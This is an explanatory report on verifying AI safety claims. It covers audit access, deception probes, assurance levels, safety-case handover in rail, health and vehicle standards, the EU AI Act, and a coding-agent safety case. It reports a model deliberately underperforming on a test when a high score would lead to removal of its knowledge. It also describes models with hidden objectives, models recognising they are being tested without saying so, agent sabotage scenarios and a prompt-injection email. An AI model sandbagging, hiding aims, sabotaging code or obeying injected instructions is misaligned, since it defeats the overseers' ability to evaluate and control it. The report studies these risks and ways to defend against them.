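Models can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of arithmetic questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but because the researchers planted the incentive, it doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary tests.

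### The audit gap

Laws and policies may require more than behavioural tests can provide. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call this the "audit gap". It is the difference between the model access assumed by the evidence a law or policy accepts and the access independent evaluators can get.

Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can establish that a model's bias or robustness is within set limits, or that the model has a certain capability, but not that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Whether tests can show that a capability is absent depends on how broad the claim is. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on what a model can do, but not for the claim that it has no catastrophic capability, because that claim covers many more routes to harm and testers could easily miss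 one.

The term *fragile assurance* refers to a safety claim that independent parties cannot reliably check, or that is stronger than its evidence supports. Such a claim may still be true.

To show how widespread the gap is, they coded 21 instruments, from the EU AI Act to AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks. They compared the access each instrument assumes with what evaluators such as AISI, METR and Apollo Research routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if the access evaluators received was sufficient, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access was not in general use. Sixteen were amber and three were red. Singapore's AI Verify programme was partly green, because it mostly limits itself to properties that outsiders can test. One UN resolution received no colour.

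### How reliable is the coding?

The colours do not consistently follow the stated rule. Eight of the amber instruments, including the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and Japan's guidelines for business, assume only behavioural access. Evaluators already have that access, so all eight should be green under the rule, which would halve the number of amber instruments.

Instruments with the same access code also receive different colours. California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act's article on the most capable general-purpose models both assume behavioural tests and documents, but SB-53 is red and the EU article is amber. Seth and Sankarapu appear to have coded SB-53 by the evidence it accepts but coloured it by the claims they think it implies. The law requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report means little unless the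 developer can show that its model has no hidden objectives. That is a reasonable standard for good evidence, but a developer could comply with the law without meeting it.

The paper checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. SB-53 was one of the four, yet the paper wrongly says it has no civil penalties.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgement. The overall result held when they changed the colours of five disputed instruments. But they kept the assumption that each instrument implies some claim about hidden properties, and that assumption produces the result. The count of 21 is therefore weak evidence about what laws require. The argument about what behaviour can show does not depend on that count, and it applies to any safety case that claims a model has no hidden aim.

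### Does anyone need proof of absence?

Many laws instead require companies to follow a sound process of assessing risks, keeping records, testing their systems and reporting incidents. Regulators take the same approach in other fields where certainty is unattainable. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the audit gap may be partly deliberate for this reason, but argue that some legal texts still contain claims that go beyond what the process can deliver.

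This defence works better for a law than for a safety case. A company can comply with a duty to test without claiming that its model is safe, but whoever writes a safety case does claim that the system is safe enough. Careful work does not establish that claim if the tests could not have revealed the danger.

The author can, however, base the safety case on containment, which does not depend on the model's aims. Reviewers can test containment directly by trying to break it, but it can fail, as OpenAI's did in July and September 2026.

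A different reply is to give reviewers better access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case for this. Auditors who have a model's weights can mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. They can also choose better tests if they have documents about its training. The paper also describes technical, physical and legal safeguards that would protect the developer's secrets.

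METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release using ordinary access through Anthropic's programming interface, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It drew on much more internal information for a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Documents and interviews can show how a developer trained a model and what its own tests found, but they cannot reveal an aim that the developer has not noticed.

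### What do the assurance levels promise?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from black-box access at level 1 to ruling out significant deception by the company at level 4. They describe level 1 as the best existing practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier developers. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers.

The auditor takes less on the company's word at each higher level. At the lower levels, an auditor can mainly comment on a particular system, while at the higher levels the auditor examines the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise files that are too sensitive to share.

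The levels mostly measure how far an auditor has to trust the company rather than the model. At level 4, an auditor could be sure that the company had disclosed everything it knew, yet a model with a hidden aim could have deceived them both. An audit at that level would need reliable ways to read the model's internals as well as permission to look at them.

### Would access to internals settle the matter?

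A *linear probe* is one of the simplest ways to read a model's internals. It is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The pattern might be one that accompanies a lie. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which such probes separated honest from deceptive answers with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

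Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most of the probe's alarms will be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 in a million answers are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Reviewers can use the probe to select answers for closer inspection, but an alarm alone cannot establish whether a particular answer is deceptive.

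A model's internals can also reveal things that its outputs do not. Another study cited by Seth and Sankarapu found that some reasoning models form an internal intention to refuse a harmful request, but this intention drops sharply before they answer. Seth and Sankarapu also describe an auditing game in which teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools did clearly better than a team without access to the training data. Because the teams differed in their data as well as their tools, the game does not show how much the tools contributed.

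Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer would support a safety claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that scores at least 0.95 on examples the developer has not seen
- an experiment that disables or replaces parts of the model's activity to find out which parts produce the safe behaviour
- a comparison showing that the behaviour's internal basis appeared during safety training

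An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware, without taking the weights away, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. In their estimate, the first kind of evidence and smaller versions of the second are practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full set of evidence is not yet practical for the largest models.

A more basic limitation is that the pilot covers only claims a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A verifier can't check this way that a model has no hidden objectives, because nobody has a list of every objective it might hide. The pilot could strengthen the evidence for claims that behaviour already supports fairly well, but it would not settle the hardest ones. A developer might also train a model to produce internal patterns that satisfy the probe without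 making the model safer, which is why Seth and Sankarapu want three kinds of evidence instead of one.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. When Anthropic used this tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed occasions when the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Because training does not directly reward the descriptions for being faithful, the team confirmed its findings by other methods.

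Tools for reading a model's internal activity are becoming more necessary as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its steps. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but its interpretability team said in the same December update that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before, similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

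The leading interpretability teams have also become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar move that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Neel Nanda, who works on that team, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but adds that a failure to do so "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

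How far a clean reading from a probe lowers the chance of a hidden aim depends on whether the probe can detect the kind of deception in question. Suppose a reviewer sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a probe catches 95% of models with one and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A clean reading then lowers the chance to about 0.6%. But researchers trained the probe on lies they already knew about. If there is only a 50% chance that it can detect this model's kind of deception, and it would otherwise flag the model just 1% of the time, a clean reading lowers the chance only to 5.5%. To justify a lower figure, the reviewer needs evidence that the probe detects forms of deception it was not trained on.

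## How do existing safety rules divide the proof?

The maker of a component often does not know what product the component will end up in. Engineers solved this problem long before modern AI by splitting the proof of safety. The maker states its assumptions about how the component will be used, and the *integrator*, who builds the component into a larger system, has to show that those assumptions hold there. Rules for hospital software, high-risk AI and driverless cars also split the proof, but they differ in how much the user has to show and who checks it.

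### Conditions that travel with a component

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind a *safety element out of context*. For example, a chip maker might design a processor for braking systems before any carmaker has ordered it, and assume that another device in the car will restart the processor within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. The carmaker's engineers later check this assumption against the real car. If a restart takes 50 milliseconds, they can change the car, have the chip changed, or show that the longer delay is harmless.

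IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires the supplier of a component to provide a *safety manual*. The manual gives the component's exact version, the limits on its use, the ways it can fail, and how often it is likely to fail. It also covers any maintenance that these failure rates depend on.

To see why maintenance matters, consider an invented valve that shuts off the gas at a chemical plant in an emergency. The valve can jam without anyone noticing, because it normally stays open. A jam is equally likely to start at any time between two tests, so it lasts for half the interval on average before someone finds it. The chance that the valve is jammed when the plant needs it is therefore about

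½ × (jams per hour) × (hours between tests).

If a valve jams once in a million hours and the plant tests it every year, the average chance that it is jammed when needed is 0.44%. This meets the 1% limit for the second-lowest of the standard's four safety levels. If the plant tests it only every three years, the chance rises to 1.3% and the same valve no longer qualifies for that level.

The condition "test every year" therefore has to reach the people who run the plant. The valve maker puts it in the safety manual. The engineering firm that designs the shutdown system relies on it in its calculations but will not be there to test the valve for the next 20 years, so it passes the condition to the plant's operator. The operator adds the test to its maintenance schedule and keeps records showing that the test was done.

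The European railway signalling standard, EN 50129, makes this handover a formal rule. A safety case for a signalling product lists its *application conditions*, the assumptions about use that someone else must meet. Anyone who relies on that case in a larger one must either show that each condition holds or pass it on as a condition of their own case. The railway operator is last in the chain, so it must show that all the remaining conditions hold. An independent assessor can follow each condition along this chain without examining the product's inner workings.

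The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows what can happen when a component is reused but the conditions it depends on are not passed on with it. Engineers reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that relied on a velocity-related value staying small. The value did stay small on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the value grew too large for the software to store. The navigation system shut down, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight. The software had worked as designed, but nobody had checked its assumption against Ariane 5's flight path.

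A supplier can misuse formal handover to pass on work it should do itself. A list of 200 application conditions protects the supplier on paper, but a small operator may be unable to meet or even understand them all.

### Two safety cases in the English health service

The English health service requires a safety case from each side. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that deploy them. Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains how they fit together:

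1. The manufacturer identifies how its product could harm patients and reduces the risks it can control.
2. It writes a Clinical Safety Case Report, which includes any *transferred* risk controls that the deployer has to carry out.
3. It gives the report to the deployer, who has a right to ask for it.
4. The deployer assesses the product in its own setting, puts the transferred controls in place and looks for new risks, such as changes to how staff work.

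Suppose a company sells the hypothetical triage assistant to an English hospital as part of a patient-record system. One hazard is that the assistant rates a heart attack as non-urgent. The company can program the software to flag every patient with chest pain, and it can test that control itself. It cannot make nurses read each output, so it transfers that control to the hospital. The hospital then has to show that it has enough nurses, that it has trained them, and that they still read the outputs on a busy night.

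The hospital gets more from this arrangement than from ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices. Under that standard, Shahidipour notes, a manufacturer must tell users about the risks that remain but can keep its risk documents to itself. The two English standards exclude software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump, and standalone medical software that is not part of a health IT system.

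Each organisation appoints its own clinical safety officer to oversee work on its safety case, and nobody outside the two organisations has to approve either one. NHS buyers routinely check that a manufacturer has complied with DCB0129, so a buyer may be the first outsider to read the manufacturer's safety case.

The legal duty is also weaker than Shahidipour's word "mandatory" might suggest. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. In English law, this generally means they must take the standards seriously and depart from them only for a good reason. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025 and, since February 2026, can also be applied to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

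### What the health service's review found

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts. All the groups wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory, and none found another standard that could replace the two existing ones. They also identified serious gaps, including in AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after a product goes live. They considered enforcement too weak and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply.

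In 2026, NHS England opened a consultation on revising both standards, which it accepts do not adequately address the risks of AI. It also notes that suppliers now update software continuously in small steps, whereas they used to design, build and deliver a system once. A manufacturer's safety case can therefore go out of date soon after the hospital has based its own safety case on it.

Manufacturers and deployers also disagree about who should do what. Whitton (2025), in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, complains that some hospital safety officers try to review the manufacturer's entire technical file. She argues that having two roles is pointless if the hospital's officer and the manufacturer's officer carry out the same assessment. Hospitals sometimes ask for sensitive documents when it is unclear whether their contracts entitle them to do so. Some hospital safety officers want manufacturers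 to take on more of the work. Whitton replies that international companies might give the UK lower priority if its rules become too burdensome.

Whitton writes for a consultancy that sells help with these standards, and she gives no figures on how often the duplication occurs. NHS England's focus groups asked for less duplication between the standards, but its summary does not say that hospitals repeat manufacturers' assessments. Some repetition is useful, since a hospital's officer may spot a hazard that the manufacturer missed. But the officer's time is limited, and nobody else will check whether the hospital's nurses are reading the outputs.

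### What the EU AI Act asks of each side

The EU AI Act places most of the proof on the *provider*, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For a high-risk system, the provider has three main tasks:

- **Risk management.** The provider identifies the risks of the intended use and of misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and reduces them to an acceptable level.
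- **Instructions for use.** The provider tells deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is, which circumstances could make it dangerous, and what human oversight it needs.
- **Conformity assessment.** Before the system goes on sale, the provider shows that it meets the Act's requirements.

The instructions for use contain many of the conditions that a safety case would declare as assumptions. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure the data suits the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

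Most deployers do not have to prove in advance that they can meet the provider's conditions. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system, but this assessment is narrower than the safety case an English hospital writes under DCB0160.

Readers may also wrongly take "assessment" to mean outside scrutiny. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, which may involve a notified body.

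The Act also does not require a safety case. The provider's technical documentation has to demonstrate compliance with a set of requirements, which a provider could do without arguing that the system as a whole is safe enough. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, propose filling this gap with a structured safety argument. Engineers cannot specify the correct output for every input to an AI system, so meeting a list of requirements is not enough. With a structured argument, a notified body could examine each claim and its evidence separately and see where the reasoning is weak. This is still a proposal, and the team acknowledges that notified bodies lack an accepted, systematic method for assessing AI.

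### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose for which a high-risk system was assessed also counts as a substantial modification. A hospital that decided to use an adults-only triage assistant for children would probably become the provider. A nurse who did so once by mistake would be departing from the instructions but would not have changed the system's purpose.

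If the hypothetical triage hospital were in the EU, it would be a provider from the start, because it built its own assistant from a general-purpose model and the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk. It would then have to produce evidence about a model it did not train.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives such organisations more help. When a deployer or another company takes over as provider, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

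The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company could therefore avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms of use. Another rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model inside it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The exemption does not mention that rule, so it is unclear how much a supplier could still withhold from a customer who ignores its terms.

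### When the EU duties start

In December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

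Machinery now follows a separate route. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that started using a triage system in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the rules for years if its design did not change significantly. If the supplier replaced the underlying model, someone would have to decide whether that change was significant, and the clinic might not know about it.

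### Driverless vehicles

Regulators of driverless vehicles come closest to requiring a full safety case for an AI system. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related sets of rules, one for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and one under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft for the second group, the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system, with periodic internal and external audits, for as long as the vehicles are in use. It must declare the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, including road types, weather and lighting. After launch, it must monitor the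 vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities.

The authorities may audit the manufacturer and ask for demonstrations or more tests. The rules set no numerical limit on crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the UN meeting reports, confirms that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

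Road tests alone could hardly provide the proof. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles do no worse. The rules therefore also allow evidence from test tracks and simulations, but the manufacturer must show that its simulations are realistic enough to rely on.

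The version for countries that recognise each other's approvals was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version takes effect in a country only through that country's own laws, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it.

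In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to document that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The original text defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer therefore makes a comparative argument, like the one in the tender-scoring pilot. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. The manufacturer must also explain how the vehicle will stay safe if it meets conditions outside its declared domain, for example by stopping. National governments can still regulate the companies that run driverless transport services.

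In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, leaving states as the main regulators of their operation on public roads. A manufacturer may write a safety case, but federal law does not require an authority to approve it before the vehicle is sold.

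### Who catches a departure from the declared use?

| Rules | Who declares the conditions | Who checks | If use departs from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component standards for cars, industry and railways | The component's maker | The integrator, and on railways an independent assessor | The integrator changes the design or shows that the difference is harmless |
| English health service | The manufacturer for the product, the deployer for its own setting | Each side's own safety officer, and NHS buyers | The deployer should reassess the risk, but the penalties are unclear |
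| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider, in the instructions for use | The provider or a notified body before sale, and authorities afterwards | The deployer may be fined or become the provider |
| EU approval of driverless vehicles | The manufacturer, in the operational design domain | The approval authority or its technical service | The vehicle must respond safely, for example by stopping |
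| US federal vehicle rules | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | The federal regulator, mostly after sale | State rules on operation apply |

The railway standard has the strictest paperwork requirements, because someone has to answer for every condition. The EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement. A deployer must follow the instructions, but it does not have to show before launch how it will meet each one. A hospital might never have had enough nurses to check the assistant's outputs, and an authority might discover this only after a patient was harmed.

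The rules for driverless vehicles depend less on the user. A passenger cannot be expected to know whether the fog is too thick for the car's sensors, so the manufacturer has to build a response into the vehicle and show that it works. The maker of a triage assistant could likewise build in a date-of-birth check to enforce the condition "adults only". Meeting the condition would then depend much less on what staff remember, and the maker could test the check before sale. The hospital would still be responsible for the nurse's reading of each output.

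## What should AI developers and deployers each have to prove?

A sensible starting point is for the developer and the deployer each to prove what only it can observe. Most recent proposals for AI tend to divide the work this way, but they differ on how much a developer must show before release and who must act when a fact is missing.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the most demanding rule for developers. A regulator would list the risks that matter and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer would have to show that its work keeps every risk below its limit. Tests by outsiders that found no danger would not be enough.

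The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sets no such limits.

The example limits lack a time period. Nuclear designers have to show that serious damage to a reactor core would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but "1 in 100,000" could mean per year, per model or per company. If the limit applies to each model and 50 models are in use, the combined chance could be as high as 1 in 2,000. A regulator would have to specify what the limit covers before anyone could comply.

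Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internals and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One suggested test starts with 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when there are signs that someone is watching. The testers choose inputs on which all the models behave identically, so the developer can find the deceptive ones only by examining the models' internals. A developer that failed this test would have little basis for claiming it could detect deception in its own product.

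### Would the rule amount to a ban?

Critics object that nobody knows how to prove a powerful model safe, so a duty to prove it would stop development. Supporters reply that the duty is to provide evidence of safety, and that the regulator decides how much is enough. On this view, a developer does not need to be certain that its model is safe, but it needs more evidence than the absence of known problems.

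The reply works well for weaker models. If good tests show that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, its developer can meet the burden of proof today. The reply is less convincing for a model that can give such help. Testing cannot establish a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that has never happened, so the developer would have to rely partly on expert estimates. If a regulator refused such estimates, it would in effect ban the model, but accepting them too readily would make the limit meaningless.

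The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. After an unclear result, a developer can release a model if testers have to show danger, but must wait if it has to show safety itself. The right rule therefore depends on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to delay a safe one. Delay has downsides, as critics of slow drug approvals point out, and a careful developer that waits may fall behind a careless one in another country. But a delayed model can still be released later, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. That supports a strict rule for catastrophic risks and a looser one for harms that people can notice and correct.

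As a middle course, permission to use an AI system could lapse when its conditions are no longer met. deVadoss cites US drug regulation as a model. Regulators can approve some drugs early on condition that the maker completes further studies, and can withdraw approval if those studies fail. Conditional permission suits an AI system that staff can switch off, but not a model whose weights anyone can download.

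### Component safety cases

A developer could not know how each customer would use its model, even if it met every limit. Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to provide a component safety case with each frontier model, as suppliers already do in the rail and car industries. The developer would prove a claim about the model under stated application conditions, and the customer would prove that its own system meets those conditions.

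For example, a developer might claim that its coding agent cannot get a harmful change into a finished product if the agent cannot alter the testing tools and two people review every change that affects safety. A customer would then have to show that the agent cannot alter the customer's testing tools and that the reviews take place.

The developer would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and how often. It would publish its capability tests in a form that helps customers decide how strong an adversary their controls must withstand. All this information would apply to one identified configuration, so customers would know when a change made the information out of date.

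The most useful component case would show that the model is unable to cause harm whatever the customer does. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such arguments will hold for the most capable models. A case showing that a model is too well aligned to cause harm in any setting would also work, but they don't know of one. For now, customers have to build their own controls and argue that those controls are sufficient.

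### The RobotCorp trial

To see how much work this involves, Barrett and colleagues wrote a draft safety case for RobotCorp, their fictional robot-maker, which wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp already has an accepted safety case for code written by humans, so the new case had to cover only the risks that the agent adds. Four people, helped by two others, played the experts who write the case and the manager who relies on it.

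They first tried to use Google DeepMind's scheming case as the component case. It was unsuitable for three reasons:

- **It relied on Google's oversight.** Barrett and colleagues conclude that what DeepMind presented as an inability argument really depended on controls, which a customer does not get with the model.
- **Its threshold for harm was too high.** RobotCorp could accept losses of no more than $10 million, a hundredth of the external reviewers' threshold. A model that cannot cause a billion-dollar disaster might still injure a factory worker.
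- **It had unanswered defeaters.** RobotCorp would have inherited every doubt that DeepMind and the reviewers had left open.

The team then narrowed the plan from general use across the company to use by product developers only, excluding the engineers who build RobotCorp's safety systems. The main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the whole life of the products containing the agent's code.

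The team divided this allowance among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Highest acceptable chance | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

These three figures add up to 1 in 10,000. The draft then wrongly gives the whole allowance for scheming to flaws in the robots' code, leaving nothing for harm the agent might do directly, such as diverting company money to pay for computing. The team had not finished dividing the allowance at this level or explained why 1 in 10,000 was the right target.

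RobotCorp would need two main layers of protection against harmful code. Physical limits on the robots would work whatever the software did. Checks on the code would be designed for an agent that programs at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read all its review procedures. RobotCorp would have to show that:

- every change corresponds to an approved request
- several different tools check the code, in a place the agent cannot alter
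- software examines the agent's changes together, in case it has spread an attack across several of them
- two people review safety-related changes without first seeing the agent's explanation
- staff can suspend the agent and remove its work from every product under development.

If the model, its supporting software or its permissions changed, the agent could still propose code, but nobody could add that code to a product until RobotCorp had repeated the tests.

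None of the evidence for the code checks existed yet, so the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to spend more money on building and testing the controls. This was sensible, but it means the trial does not show that a customer can complete such a case. When the team compared the draft with official British guidance on insider threats, they also found that they had not considered an agent that manipulates employees or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

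A simplified calculation shows that a good component case could greatly reduce the testing a deployer has to do. Suppose the physical limits stop nine out of ten harmful flaws, and the code checks fail independently of them. RobotCorp's draft assumes that the agent is misaligned, so suppose it is certain to attempt sabotage once. To keep the chance of harm below 1 in 40,000, the code checks could miss at most 1 attempt in 4,000. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, RobotCorp would have to plant about 12,000 harmful changes and catch them all to show this. If the developer could prove that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of attempting sabotage, the checks could miss 1 in 40, and 120 planted changes would be enough. Developers cannot yet prove this, so customers need much stronger controls.

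### Who is at fault when a condition fails?

Engineers can write a two-sided promise as an *assume-guarantee contract*. A component guarantees a result *G* as long as an assumption *A* about its surroundings holds. In logic, the component keeps the contract whenever

(not *A*) or *G*

is true. If the assumption fails, the component owes nothing.

Taken literally, this excuses too much. Suppose a supplier guarantees that the triage assistant will flag every patient with chest pain, as long as the hospital uses it only for adults (*A*). On Monday the assistant misses a man with chest pain, and on Tuesday a nurse uses it for a child. *A* is false over the two days as a whole, so the supplier has technically kept its contract.

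*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) avoids this by considering the order of events. A component is at fault if its assumption had held at every moment up to and including the failure. The supplier is therefore responsible for Monday's missed patient, whatever happened on Tuesday. If the nurse had used the assistant for the child first, the supplier would not be responsible.

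This rule suits the short robot runs that Damera and colleagues studied, because each run starts afresh. In a hospital, it would be harsh to let one 16-year-old's visit cancel the supplier's guarantee for the next six months. A better contract would apply the condition to each patient separately. Both sides would also need reliable, timestamped records to establish what failed first.

The same logic can be used to work out what a new component must prove when the rest of the system is already fixed:

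- It may assume the conditions set for the whole system, plus everything the other components guarantee.
- It must guarantee the system's goal, plus everything the other components assume about it.

People often leave out the last part, and Damera and colleagues show why it matters. In a simulated warehouse, a robot had to drive to a dock without coming within 0.40 metres of a worker. Its positioning software was accurate at rest only if the robot had turned slowly before stopping. One controller passed every test of the driving task but turned too fast. In all nine full simulations, the robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock and reported that it had arrived. The positioning software gave the wrong position, but the controller was at fault because it had already broken the software's assumption about turning speed.

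The researchers also compared two sets of requirements on 384 control designs. When the requirements covered only the driving task, 112 designs passed, but 88 of them were unsafe if the other components performed only as well as guaranteed. When the requirements also accounted for the other components' assumptions and margins of error, 12 designs passed, and all 12 were safe.

A hospital is in the same position as the robot's controller. It has to prove that patients are safe overall and that it meets every condition the supplier relies on. It cannot prove the second if the supplier never wrote those conditions down.

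### Dividing the work among four parties

deVadoss divides the work among more parties, and gives the model's developer no separate role:

| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Declares the configuration and the expected mix of tasks, and pays for separate audits of small groups |
| Independent adjudicator | Draws the sealed audit sample and decides which outcomes were failures |
| Regulator | Sets each company's error budget and decides which groups need their own audit |
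| Platform, such as a cloud provider or app store | Checks the configuration, records the real mix of tasks, and can refuse service to a system without a valid certificate |

An advantage of this arrangement is that, although the deployer makes the claim, others choose the test and judge the results. It also gives courts a clear standard. A deployer that kept using a system after its certificate expired, or after an alarm, would have broken a duty it had put on record, so an injured person would not have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done.

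The weak point of deVadoss's proposal is that cloud companies and app stores would become the main enforcers, and deVadoss leaves open who would supervise them. Some cloud companies also develop AI models, so a company could end up enforcing the rules on customers who use models the company itself developed.

### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each of an AI agent's actions before it happens, which would avoid having to prove anything about the model. A system called the Airlock, placed between the agent and its tools, blocks each action unless the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract.

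In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's AI agent books a family's holiday. It may spend up to €2,000 and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent cannot prove that this keeps to the contract, so the passport is not sent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold regardless of the agent's goals if certain assumptions about the surrounding system are true, such as that the payment company never charges more than it was told to.

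They propose dealing with each assumption in one or more of four ways:

| Treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Prove it | The software always records a payment before sending it |
| Assign it to a named party | The payment company promises to respect the spending limit |
| Reduce the risk | The software checks each booking confirmation against the request |
| Accept the risk | The parties acknowledge that the contract may not cover everything they care about |

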